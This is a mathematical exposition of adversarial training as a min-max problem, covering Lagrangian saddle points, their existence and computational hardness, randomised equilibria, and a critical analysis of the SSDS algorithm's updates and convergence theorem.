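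The number of patterns is another obstacle. For ordinary training, with n examples whose data matrix has rank r, it can be as large as 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 100 examples of rank 10. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. For ordinary training, they prove that one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the optimal value after a number of samples proportional to n. This does not bound the distance to the true optimum, because many patterns that are each unlikely to be sampled could still lower the value together.

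In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) obtain an exact result by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic that approximates it, 0.09s² + 0.5s + 0.47. They prove that, for binary classification under an ℓ2 budget, adversarial training of a wide enough network has the same optimal value as a convex semidefinite program (one whose variables include matrices constrained to have no negative eigenvalues). The optimal weights can be recovered from the program's solution.

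A budget multiplier works well with a quadratic network because maximising a quadratic over an ℓ2 ball has no duality gap when the constraint uses the squared norm, even if the quadratic is convex. For example, the maximum of u² over |u| ≤ 1 is 1, and the Lagrangian u² − v(u² − 1) also equals 1 for every u when v = 1. If the constraint is instead written as |u| − 1 ≤ 0, the Lagrangian is unbounded above for every v.

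Kuelbs and colleagues also restate the ReLU program of Bai and colleagues but do not mention that it is only an upper bound. Their derivation replaces the perturbed network with its linear form, which is valid only while no unit switches on or off.

On a small breast-cancer dataset, their exactly trained quadratic network kept 76% accuracy under the largest FGSM attack, compared with 15% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. FGSM may not find the worst perturbation for a quadratic network, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. For CIFAR-10, they retrained only the last two layers of a deep network and improved on a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss changes little when the weights change. In that experiment, they did not compare the method with PGD training of the whole network. They also centred the perturbation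 ball on the features entering the last two layers, so the exact result does not apply to perturbations of the image.

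## The full Lagrangian and when it has a saddle point

In adversarial training, the trainer must keep t at or above the total worst-case loss, and the attacker must keep each perturbation within its budget. Esfandiari and colleagues attach multipliers to both constraints to obtain a single total Lagrangian, whose saddle points solve the training problem. They argue that a saddle point exists if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbations. Most classifiers, including linear ones, do not meet these conditions.

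### The two sides

The total Lagrangian is

F = t + λ( Σᵢ [ L(w, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) − vᵢ h(uᵢ) ] − t )

We minimise the Lagrangian over the weights w, the bound t and the budget multipliers vᵢ ≥ 0, and maximise it over the epigraph multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the perturbations uᵢ.

Each player controls the multipliers on the other player's constraints. If the trainer sets t below the total worst-case loss, the maximising side can drive F to infinity by raising λ. If a perturbation exceeds its budget, h(uᵢ) is positive, so the minimising side can drive F to minus infinity by raising vᵢ, as long as λ is positive. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, the perturbations make up about 154 million variables. There are also 50,000 budget multipliers, one t and one λ.

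An artificial loss with one weight and one training example shows how the parts fit together:

L(w, u) = (w − 3)² + 2wu − u², with h(u) = u² − 1

This loss is convex in w and strictly concave in u, and the budget allows any u between −1 and 1. When w is at least 1, the worst perturbation is u = 1, and the robust loss is (w − 3)² + 2w − 1 = (w − 2)² + 4. The best weight is w = 2, with a robust loss of 4. The saddle point of F is w = 2, t = 4, v = 1 on the minimising side and λ = 1, u = 1 on the maximising side. Fixing one side at a time confirms this:

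- With w, t and v fixed, F = 4 − 2λ(u − 1)², which is never above 4.
- With λ and u fixed, F = (w − 2)² + 4, which is never below 4.

### The existence proof

The training problem fixes an order of play. The trainer chooses w and t, then the maximising side chooses λ and u, and v comes last:

min over w, t of max over λ of max over u of min over v of F

To establish a saddle point, the proof has to show that minimizing jointly over w, t and v and maximizing over λ and u gives the same value in either order. Esfandiari and colleagues do this in three exchanges of the order.

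1. **v moves ahead of u and λ.** For fixed w and t, the attacker maximises a concave function over a convex set, so the inner problem has no duality gap. If the worst-case loss is at most t, the term with λ contributes zero in either order. If it is greater than t, the term is infinite in either order.
2. **λ moves ahead of w and t.** The robust loss is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex in w. Minimising t subject to the loss bound is then a convex problem, which also has no duality gap.
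3. **u moves ahead of w and t.** For fixed λ, the function t + λ(ΣL − t) is convex in w and t and concave in u, so a minimax theorem allows the exchange.

The first two exchanges rely on strong duality, which normally requires a Slater point, meaning a point that satisfies the constraints strictly. The proof does not state this condition, but it holds here because a perturbation of zero lies strictly inside any ball of positive radius, and the trainer can always raise t above the robust loss.

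Even when both orders give the same value, a saddle point exists only if some weights attain the minimum, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee. For example, L(w, u) = e^(−w) − u² satisfies all of them and has the value 0 in both orders. It has no saddle point because the worst-case loss, e^(−w), keeps falling as w grows but never reaches 0. The running example with unbounded weights has no saddle point for the same reason. Bounding the weights or adding a penalty on their squared length fixes this.

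The proof needs separate exchanges because F is not jointly concave in λ and u, which multiply each other. In the example, with the minimising side fixed, F = 4 − 2λ(u − 1)². F equals 4 at (λ, u) = (0, 3) and at (2, 1). A concave function would be at least 4 at their midpoint (1, 2), but F is 2 there. The standard minimax theorem therefore does not apply directly to the two blocks of variables.

For adversarial training this difficulty is avoidable, because λ must equal 1 at any saddle point, as the epigraph form showed. Setting λ = 1 cancels t and leaves

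Σᵢ [ L(w, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) − vᵢ h(uᵢ) ]

Under the same assumptions, this function is convex in w and v together and concave in u. The joint-concavity problem arises here only because the total Lagrangian treats the multiplier as a variable, even though its value is known. The problem is real in robust optimisation more generally, where the objective may be unrelated to the uncertain constraint and the right multiplier is unknown.

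### The optimality conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe a solution through gradients and multipliers. The table shows what each condition becomes at λ = 1, with the loss bound written for the sum of the losses, as in the total Lagrangian.

| Condition | In general | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are stationary | λ Σᵢ ∇_w L = 0 | Σᵢ ∇_w L = 0 |
| The bound is stationary | 1 − λ = 0 | satisfied |
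| Each perturbation is stationary | ∇_u L = vᵢ ∇h(uᵢ) | the same |
| The loss bound holds | ΣL ≤ t | follows from the next row |
| λ is zero unless the bound is tight | λ(ΣL − t) = 0 | t = ΣL |
| The budget holds | h(uᵢ) ≤ 0 | the same |
| vᵢ is zero unless the budget is used up | vᵢ h(uᵢ) = 0 | the same |

Both multipliers must also be non-negative.

For a perturbation strictly inside the budget, the multiplier vᵢ and the gradient of the loss are both zero. On the edge of the budget, the loss may still increase, but only in the direction that would break the constraint. The multiplier measures how much the attacker would gain from a larger budget. In the example, the gradient of the loss with respect to u is 2w − 2u = 2 and that of h is 2u = 2, so v = 1. Raising the limit on u² from 1 to 1.1 raises the smallest robust loss from 4 to about 4.09, close to the predicted increase of 0.1.

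At λ = 1, the conditions require perturbations at which a gradient attack would stop, and weights at which the average gradient over the perturbed examples is zero. These conditions are not specific to the epigraph form, since ordinary adversarial training with PGD would also satisfy them if it converged. SSDS and PGD training therefore look for the same stationary points by different methods.

Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that the KKT points and the saddle points of F are the same. One direction of the proof relies on F being concave in u and convex in w, because otherwise a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a maximum in u and a minimum in w. For a deep network, a KKT point can be a saddle point, but it can also be a point where changing u alone would increase F or changing w alone would decrease it.

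### Which losses satisfy the assumptions

A linear classifier with a convex loss cannot satisfy both assumptions. Its loss depends on the weights w and the perturbation u only through the product w·(x + u). If the loss is a convex function of this product, as the logistic loss is, it is convex in w and in u separately, so it cannot be strictly concave in u. When the input has two or more coordinates, strict concavity also fails because moving u at right angles to w does not change the loss.

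A saddle point can exist anyway, as the running example showed for weights of length at most 1. With the ℓ2 budget written as h(u) = ‖u‖² − 1, the total Lagrangian has a saddle point at the same weights and perturbation:

w = (0.894, 0.447), t = 0.255, v = 0.113, λ = 1, u = (−0.894, −0.447)

For these weights and this v, the penalised loss L − vh has another local maximum at a perturbation of length about 3.3. The loss there is 0.247, below its value of 0.255 at the saddle point.

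If we write the same disc using h(u) = ‖u‖ − 1, the inner problem has a duality gap, so there is no longer a saddle point. Whether a saddle point exists can therefore depend on how we write the budget, even when the allowed perturbations are the same.

A deep network fails both assumptions, because its loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weights but not the classifier. If the loss were convex in the weights, averaging the two versions would give a network at least as good as either, but averaging makes the two units identical and usually changes what the network computes. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with PGD restarts, which is consistent with the loss not being concave in the perturbation. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks do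 not meet the assumptions, and suggest that weaker assumptions would give weaker convergence results. Their existence theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the networks on which they test SSDS.

### Restoring joint concavity

Krzysztof Postek and Shimrit Shtern, in *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation*, remove the difficulty with λ and u by changing variables. They study a general robust problem, which minimises a linear cost subject to several constraints that must hold for every value of the uncertain data:

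min over w of c·w, subject to g_j(w, u_j) ≤ 0 for every j and every u_j in its uncertainty set

Its Lagrangian contains the products λ_j g_j(w, u_j), which are not jointly concave in λ_j and u_j. Postek and Shtern replace u_j by the scaled variable ũ_j = λ_j u_j, so that each product becomes

λ_j g_j(w, ũ_j/λ_j)

This term is the perspective of g_j, so it is jointly concave in λ_j and ũ_j when g_j is concave. The term is zero when λ_j is zero. The allowed pairs, with λ_j ≥ 0 and ũ_j in λ_j times the uncertainty set, form a convex cone.

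In the one-weight example, the change of variables turns 4 − 2λ(u − 1)² into 4 − 2(ũ − λ)²/λ. The two points used earlier become (λ, ũ) = (0, 0) and (2, 2). Their midpoint is now (1, 1), where the value is 4, as concavity requires. At λ = 0, where the perturbation has no effect, the new variables merge every u into the single point ũ = 0.

The method requires that

- each g_j is convex in w and concave in u_j;
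- the uncertainty sets are convex and compact, and the set of allowed decisions is closed and convex;
- some decision attains the optimum;
- a Slater point exists, at which every robust constraint holds strictly.

Postek and Shtern prove that, under these conditions, the saddle points of the new function correspond to those of the robust problem's Lagrangian.

The Slater point also bounds the sum of the multipliers, which is at most the difference in objective value between the Slater point and the optimum, divided by the smallest slack at the Slater point. (The printed formula uses the largest slack, but the derivation gives the smallest.) In the one-weight example, the objective at w = 2 and t = 5 is 1 above the optimum and the slack is 1, so λ can be at most 1, which is its true value. With this bound, an algorithm can limit its search for the multipliers to a bounded region.

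Postek and Shtern give two algorithms, both of which must project onto the cone. The subgradient saddle-point method needs a bounded set of decisions and a known Slater point to compute its step size, and its error falls in proportion to 1/√k after k steps. When the constraints are linear in w for fixed u and linear in u for fixed w, a predictor-corrector method needs neither the bounded set nor the Slater point, and its error falls in proportion to 1/k. Earlier researchers had mentioned this reformulation but objected that it lost convenient structure. Postek and Shtern show that the projection is relatively easy when projecting onto the original uncertainty set is easy.

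The reformulation helps little with adversarial training because it addresses the problem caused by the product of λ and u, which is harmless once λ equals 1. It still requires the loss to be concave in the perturbation.

### How hard it is to find a saddle point in general

Without convexity and concavity, even a smooth function may have no saddle point. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example sin(w + u). Both gradients are zero only where the sine is 1 or −1. At 1, the minimising side can lower the value by moving in either direction, and at −1 the maximising side can raise it. These moves can be arbitrarily small, so the function has no saddle point, not even a local one.

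*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that deciding whether a saddle point exists is NP-hard. This holds even for smooth functions and for approximate saddle points, where neither side can gain more than a fixed constant.

They therefore consider a weaker goal, in which neither side can improve by more than a tolerance τ when it moves alone by at most a distance r. Suppose that the function changes by at most G per unit of distance, and its gradient by at most K. The difficulty depends on r:

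- If r is below τ/G, every point qualifies, because no move that short can change the value by more than τ.
- If r is below √(2τ/K), a solution always exists, but finding one is hard in general.
- If r is comparable to the size of the whole region, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

With G = K = 1 and τ = 0.01, the first limit is 0.01 and the second is about 0.14.

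In the middle range, existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, applied to one simultaneous step of gradient descent in one variable and gradient ascent in the other. The theorem does not give an efficient way to find the fixed point, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding it is PPAD-complete. The standard PPAD problem uses an enormous directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, but following the arrows may take exponentially many steps, and no efficient general method is known. Computing a Nash equilibrium, which generalises the saddle point to other games, is also in PPAD.

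They also prove a lower bound that does not rely on unproven complexity conjectures. An algorithm that can only query the function and its gradient may need a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when the other quantities grow only polynomially. For minimisation alone, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of queries proportional to K/τ.

These results did not immediately apply to adversarial training because the hardness proof used coupled constraints, in which one player's allowed moves depend on the other player's position. In adversarial training, the attacker's budget does not depend on the weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that coupling can make even very simple problems hard. The problem is PPAD-hard for a bilinear function (linear in each variable when the other is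 fixed) if the two players have different coupled constraints. With separate constraints, a bilinear problem is convex-concave and easy to solve.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving that finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-hard when each player has a separate constraint set, even if both sets are boxes. An ℓ∞ budget is a box. Unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm, no algorithm can find approximate local solutions to all such min-max problems in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/τ.

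Earlier proofs used the coupling to keep the two players' variables close together. When the players have independent objectives, rewarding one player for imitating the other has the same effect. In a zero-sum game, that reward would give the other player an equal incentive to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni avoid this conflict by combining two PPAD-hard problems. The first is to find values for the nodes of a circuit that are consistent with its gates. A node has value 1 when the two players' variables for it are far apart, and 0 when they are close. The second problem, a linear variational inequality, is embedded in every node. At any solution of the combined game, either the whole circuit is consistent, which solves the first problem, or some node's variables are close when they should be far apart, which solves the second. An efficient algorithm for the game would therefore solve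 a PPAD-hard problem.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect the result to how these algorithms behave. In ordinary minimisation, each sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. They show that descent-ascent is a pure fixed-point problem with no such measure, which is consistent with its known tendency to cycle.

These are worst-case results about functions built to encode circuits. They make it unlikely that any efficient method works for every smooth function, but a particular network on natural images may still be easy to train. The problem is also much easier when the function is concave in u, because several algorithms can then find approximate stationary points in polynomial time, even if the function is not convex in w. Sinha and colleagues made the function concave in u by using a large enough penalty on the perturbation.

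### Solutions that respect the order of play

Adversarial training may not need a saddle point. Jin and colleagues point out that a saddle point is the natural solution of a simultaneous game, where neither player sees the other's choice. In adversarial training, the classifier is chosen first and the attacker responds to it. They call the solution to this sequential game a global minimax point, which is a pair (w, u) where w minimises the robust loss and u is a worst perturbation for that w. Such a point exists if the function is continuous and both variables range over closed, bounded sets, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

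The function (w − u)², with both variables between 0 and 1, has two minimax points, (w, u) = (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), but no saddle point. Neither minimax point is a saddle point because the trainer would gain by lowering w if u were fixed at 0, or by raising w if u were fixed at 1. In the sequential game, the trainer would not gain by lowering w from 1/2, because the attacker would respond with u = 1.

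Jin and colleagues define a local version, the local minimax point, which allows the attacker a small response to each small change in the weights. They illustrate it with

F(w, u) = −w² + 5wu − u²

Both gradients are zero at the origin. With u fixed at 0, any change in w lowers F, so the origin is not a saddle point. But if the trainer moves to w and the attacker responds with u = w, the value rises from 0 to 3w², so the origin is a local minimax point.

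Jin and colleagues prove that, in idealised settings, the stable limit points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. Other researchers had already shown that these limit points need not be saddle points. For a deep network, a local minimax point is therefore a more realistic target for SSDS than the saddle point in its convergence theorem. It is still only a local guarantee, because the definition does not cover distant perturbations, which may cause a much larger loss.

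### Equilibria when players may randomise

Another way to restore a saddle point, taken from game theory, is to let the players choose at random. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows the obstacle in games where neither player randomises. It considers two classes, counts errors directly instead of using a smooth loss, and assumes that either class can produce any input. The attacker can move each point only a limited distance, and is penalised slightly for either the share of points it moves or the average distance it moves them.

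Under these conditions, no equilibrium exists. Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only points it can get misclassified, which lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose it moves the nearby positive points across the boundary. The strip they came from now contains only negative points, so the classifier does better to label that strip negative. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best.

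This result requires the penalty. Pinot and colleagues show that without it, the attacker can reach a trivial equilibrium. If the classes are two overlapping bell curves, the attacker can shift every point towards the boundary by the full budget. The best boundary stays where it was, so neither player has a reason to change. This attacker needlessly moves points that it cannot flip or that the classifier already gets wrong.

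They also argue that a mixture of classifiers, which draws one classifier at random for each prediction, can do better than any single classifier against the penalised attacker. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and remove the penalty. The attacker may move each input to a random point within its budget, and the classifier draws its weights from a distribution. They prove that the duality gap is zero if

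- the loss is non-negative and has an upper limit;
- for each classifier, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that it can jump up at a point but not down;
- closed and bounded sets of inputs are compact, as in ordinary Euclidean space.

The loss need not be convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation, because the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities. The error count qualifies if the classifier's output is continuous in the input. The logistic loss qualifies if the weights and inputs are bounded, but it has no upper limit when the weights can grow freely.

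With zero duality gap, an approximate equilibrium exists to any desired accuracy. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the classifier may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one. An exact equilibrium exists if some distribution over weights attains the minimum. This holds for a finite collection of classifiers, and for a compact set of weights if the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights, so that it cannot jump down when the weights move away from a point. The error count is generally not lower semicontinuous, because it treats a point exactly on the boundary as an error.

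The two-parabola example shows why the classifier needs to randomise too. With the weight restricted to 0 or 2, there was a gap between the values 2 and 4 when only the attacker randomised. If the classifier chooses between the two weights with equal probability, its expected loss is 2 against either parabola, so both values equal 2.

Meunier and colleagues give a classification example on a line. The negative examples are all at 0, and the positive ones are split evenly between −1 and 1. The two classes are equally common, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier predicts positive only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each has an error of 1/4 without an attack and 1 under attack. Choosing between them at random reduces the error under attack to 3/4, because the attacker cannot move a negative point to a place where both classifiers are wrong.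 If the attacker also moves the negative points left or right at random, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

This equilibrium depends on the choice of classifiers. A classifier that always predicts positive has an error of 1/2 under any attack, which is lower than 3/4. Randomising between the two available classifiers improves on using either alone, but adding a better classifier can help more.

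For a finite collection of classifiers, the worst-case error is a convex function of the mixture probabilities. Meunier and colleagues give a subgradient method that approaches the best mixture, provided it can find nearly optimal attacks. They tested it with ten linear classifiers on a two-dimensional problem where the centres of neighbouring groups of points were 3 apart. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2.

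On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks by alternating between attacks, weight updates and updates of the mixture probabilities. The mixtures' accuracy under attack was more than one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. But training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each figure comes from the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues say that the amount of computation the experiments require makes precise conclusions difficult. A gain of this size is weak evidence that the duality gap is an important source of error in practice.

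Randomising the classifier is unnecessary when the loss is convex in the weights and the set of allowed weights is convex, because averaging the weights in a mixture gives a single classifier whose loss is no higher than the mixture's average loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for deterministic classifiers in this case. The result covers a linear classifier with logistic loss and bounded weights, which does not satisfy the concavity assumption of Esfandiari and colleagues. Concavity in u is not needed because the attacker may still randomise.

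This version still requires convexity in the weights, which limits how far it applies to classification errors. Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count under attack. For deep networks, which are not convex in their weights, their theorem still guarantees equal values if both sides randomise, but does not give an efficient way to find the strategies.

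## Updating weights, perturbations and multipliers together

PGD training searches for a bad perturbation from scratch before each weight update. Esfandiari and colleagues designed an algorithm called SSDS to find a saddle point of the total Lagrangian by taking one small step in every variable instead. SSDS also stores each image's perturbation, so the search continues the next time the image comes up. On CIFAR-10, each epoch took less than a quarter as long as with PGD training, and accuracy under a PGD attack was similar.

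### The four updates

Each step of SSDS computes new values from the current ones:

1. **Weights and bound:** w ← w − αλ ∇_w L(w, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) for a randomly chosen example i, and t ← t + α(λ − 1)
2. **Epigraph multiplier:** λ ← [λ + α(Σᵢ [L(w, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) − vᵢh(uᵢ)] − t)]₊
3. **Perturbations:** uᵢ ← uᵢ + α(∇_u L − vᵢ∇h(uᵢ)) for every example
4. **Budget multipliers:** vᵢ ← [vᵢ + αλh(uᵢ)]₊ for every example

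The symbol [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights move against the gradient of the loss at the stored perturbation, and λ scales the step. The multiplier λ rises while the total penalised loss exceeds t and falls while it is below t. Each perturbation moves up the gradient of the loss while its budget multiplier vᵢ pulls it back, and vᵢ grows while the perturbation exceeds its budget.

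The one-weight loss L = (w − 3)² + 2wu − u², with h(u) = u² − 1, shows a single step with α = 0.1:

| Variable | Before | After | At the saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| t | 2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| λ | 2 | 2.15 | 1 |
| u | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

The perturbation is inside its budget, so v falls. The penalised loss is 3.5, which is above t, so λ rises even though it is already too large. λ can fall only once t exceeds the penalised loss.

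Keivan Ebrahimi, a co-author of the SSDS paper, points out that these dynamics do not follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, unlike the standard primal-dual method for constrained problems. The gradient of the total Lagrangian with respect to uᵢ is λ(∇_u L − vᵢ∇h(uᵢ)), but SSDS leaves the factor λ out of the perturbation step, so the perturbations keep updating even when λ is zero.

### The mini-batch version

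Updating all 50,000 CIFAR-10 perturbations at every step would take too much computation. For deep networks, Esfandiari and colleagues update the weights on one batch at a time, using the stored perturbations, and then update only that batch's perturbations. Each image thus gets one attack step per epoch. The stored perturbations take up about 614 megabytes at four bytes per value. Any random crop or flip of an image during training must also be applied to its perturbation.

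The weights have an ordinary learning rate, and the other variables share a step size that decays over time. The experiments used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and an initial perturbation step size of 2. λ started at 4, and t and every v started at 1. Two other constants, both 0.01, scale the changes in λ and the effect of v on the perturbations. Esfandiari and colleagues say that a few rounds of trial and error are enough to find suitable values for a given dataset and network.

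The stored perturbations are always somewhat out of date. With batches of 100 images, the weights change 500 times between two attack steps on the same image. Jin and colleagues' result, that descent-ascent settles at local minimax points, applies in the limit where the attacker moves much faster than the trainer. In their example, F = −w² + 5wu − u², very small steps spiral into the local minimax point at the origin when the attacker is faster than the trainer, and away from it when the attacker is slower. In SSDS, the large step size of 2 may partly make up for the attacker's infrequent steps.

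The size of the attack step also depends on how well the network already classifies the image, because SSDS uses the gradient itself, whereas PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only its sign. For the linear classifier with weights (6, 8) and a clean margin of 20, the gradient with respect to the input has length 2 × 10⁻⁸, so even a step size of 2 would barely change the perturbation. An image that the network classifies confidently can therefore keep a weak perturbation for many epochs, until the weights change enough to make the gradient larger.

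### Descent-ascent without multipliers

Without t, λ and the budget multipliers, SSDS becomes stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA), which Esfandiari and colleagues use as a baseline. SGDA updates the weights to lower the loss and the stored perturbations to raise it, and uses projection to keep the perturbations within the budget. Free adversarial training is similar but trains on each batch several times in a row, whereas SGDA uses each image once per epoch.

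The budget multipliers are meant to avoid projection. For the usual budgets, avoiding it saves very little, because projection only requires clipping or rescaling. Esfandiari and colleagues concede that the multipliers are unnecessary in such cases.

Projection is harder for some budget shapes. Suppose changes to the second coordinate are more noticeable, so the budget is u₁² + 4u₂² ≤ 1. The nearest allowed point to (1, 1) is about (0.69, 0.36), and finding it requires solving an equation numerically. Scaling (1, 1) down to the boundary would give about (0.45, 0.45), which is further from (1, 1). The multiplier update uses only the value h(u) = 4 and the gradient (2, 8) at (1, 1).

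Solving one equation per image is still manageable, so the multipliers save the most computation when projection requires a full optimisation, for example when a perturbation must satisfy many constraints at once. Even then, *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* offers an alternative, which is to split complicated sets into simpler parts. Methods of this kind treat each part separately and use multipliers to make the results agree.

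### What the convergence theorem requires

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that, for a version of SSDS with step sizes α_k = γ_k/‖T_k‖, the expected values of w, t and u converge to their values at the saddle point. Here T_k is the vector of all the updates at step k, and the numbers γ_k must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1/k does. The theorem also requires the assumptions of the existence proof and a positive λ at the saddle point.

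Convergence of the expected value is weaker than convergence of each run. If half of all runs ended at w = 1 and half at w = −1, the expected weight would be 0 although no run ended there.

The proof also assumes that one saddle point satisfies the required inequalities for every randomly drawn example. This is much stronger than assuming a saddle point for the average loss. Suppose two examples have the losses (w − 1)² − u² and (w + 1)² − u². Their average is smallest at w = 0, but the first loss is smallest at w = 1 and the second at w = −1, so no single weight satisfies the inequalities for both. A network large enough to fit every perturbed example almost perfectly may come close to meeting this condition.

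The third difficulty is specific to the epigraph form. The proof assumes that the objective is strictly convex, but the objective here is t, which is linear. In proofs of this type, strict convexity makes the iterates approach the solution. When λ has its correct value of 1, the Lagrangian does not depend on t, so its gradient does not move t towards the robust loss.

### Why t and λ go round in circles

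A short calculation, which is not in the SSDS paper but follows from its update rules, shows what happens instead. Hold the total robust loss fixed at G, with the budget terms at zero. The updates for t and λ become

t ← t + α(λ − 1)

λ ← λ + α(G − t)

Let a = t − G and b = λ − 1 be the distances from the correct values. One step changes (a, b) to (a + αb, b − αa). The move is at right angles to the line from the point (G, 1), so the pair circles that point. The squared distance afterwards is

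(a + αb)² + (b − αa)² = (1 + α²)(a² + b²)

The cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the pair goes round once in about 63 steps. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or 1.64.

Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it, which contradicts the theorem as stated. A counterexample has one training example with the loss w² − u² + 1 and the budget u² ≤ 1. This loss is convex in w and strictly concave in u, and the saddle point has w = u = v = 0 and t = λ = 1. If w, u and v start at 0, with t = 1 and λ = 1.5, the weight and perturbation stay where they are while t and λ circle (1, 1). With γ_k = 1/(2k), their distance from (1, 1) starts at 0.5, never falls, and stays below 0.82, so λ stays positive and the operation [ ]₊ has no effect on λ. Because the γ_k sum to infinity, the pair keeps circling and t does not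 converge.

This counterexample concerns t, and the circling may do the weights little harm. Near a saddle point where the total loss is smooth, small changes in w and u do not affect the total penalised loss to first order, so they do not stop the rotation. t affects the weights only through λ, which changes only the length of the weight step. If the step size α is constant at 0.1 and G is fixed, the swings grow until λ reaches zero. [ ]₊ then limits them, and λ moves back and forth between 0 and about 2.2. Its average over a full cycle is 1, because t ends where it began. The learning rate for the weights therefore keeps rising and falling for no useful reason.

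### Stopping the rotation

The average of the values of t and λ is usually closer to the centre than the latest values. Under the update rules above, the average over K steps is within (r₀ + r_K)/(αK) of the centre, where r₀ and r_K are the first and last distances from the centre. A constant step size eventually makes r_K grow faster than K, so averaging helps only for a limited time. With the theorem's decreasing steps, averages weighted by step size converge for this pair. Convergence results for averages are called ergodic, and *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* analyses both of its algorithms in this way. Averaging a deep network's weights has no similar justification, because the loss is not convex in them.

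An extragradient step makes the values themselves converge. It first takes a trial step, computes the update direction there, and then applies that direction from the original point. The direction turns between the two points, so the actual step points slightly inwards. For t and λ, one extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below 1 whenever α is between 0 and 1. But each step requires two gradient computations, so using extragradient on the whole network would lose much of the time that SSDS saves.

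Another option is to minimise t + t²/2 instead of t, which gives the objective the curvature in t that the proof assumes. The new objective increases with t when t ≥ 0, so the best weights stay the same if the loss is non-negative. The update for t becomes t ← t + α(λ − 1 − t), and the extra −t damps the rotation. At the saddle point, λ is now 1 + G instead of 1. The objective is still not strictly convex in the weights.

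The next table compares these options for a fixed loss, with α = 0.1 and a starting distance of 0.5 caused by an error in λ.

| Method | Distance from the correct values after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| SSDS updates, last values | 0.82 |
| SSDS updates, average of all values | 0.13 |
| Extragradient | 0.30 |
| SSDS updates with t²/2 added to the objective | 0.004 |

The simplest solution is to fix λ at 1 from the start. This also removes t and keeps the same saddle points in the weights, perturbations and budget multipliers.

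However, a perturbation u and its budget multiplier v can also circle the saddle point. Suppose the loss on a one-pixel image is cu for positive u, and the budget constraint is u − ε ≤ 0. The updates are u ← u + α(c − v) and v ← v + α(u − ε), which have the same form as those for t and λ. The pair (u, v) circles the point (ε, c), so the perturbation repeatedly exceeds its budget. If the constraint is written as u² − ε² ≤ 0, the v in the update for u becomes 2uv, which grows with u and damps the rotation. Squaring the norm, which closed the duality gap in the running example, can therefore also help an algorithm reach the saddle point.

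### Where the experiments depart from the theory

The deep-network version of SSDS differs from the version in the theorem in several ways besides the shape of the loss.

| Part of the algorithm | Theorem | Deep-network experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Normalised, γ_k with infinite sum | Exponential decay, finite sum |
| Perturbations that move | All, at every step | Those in the current batch |
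| Pull of the budget multiplier | Gradient of h | Sign of u, scaled by 0.01 |
| Update of v | Scaled by λ | Not scaled by λ |
| What enforces the budget | The multiplier v | Projection, in SSDS-p |

Esfandiari and colleagues dropped the normalised step size because finding the norm of all of a large network's updates took too much computation. They replaced it with α_{k+1} = α_k e^(−kp), where k is the epoch and p = 0.001. Taken literally, this formula reduces the step to 0.6% of its initial size after 100 epochs and to about two billionths after 200. The remaining steps combined then have almost no effect, so a variable can stall far from the solution. If they intended α₀e^(−kp), the step is still 74% of its initial size after 300 epochs. The step sizes have a finite sum under either reading, about 40 times the initial step for the first and 1,000 times for the second.

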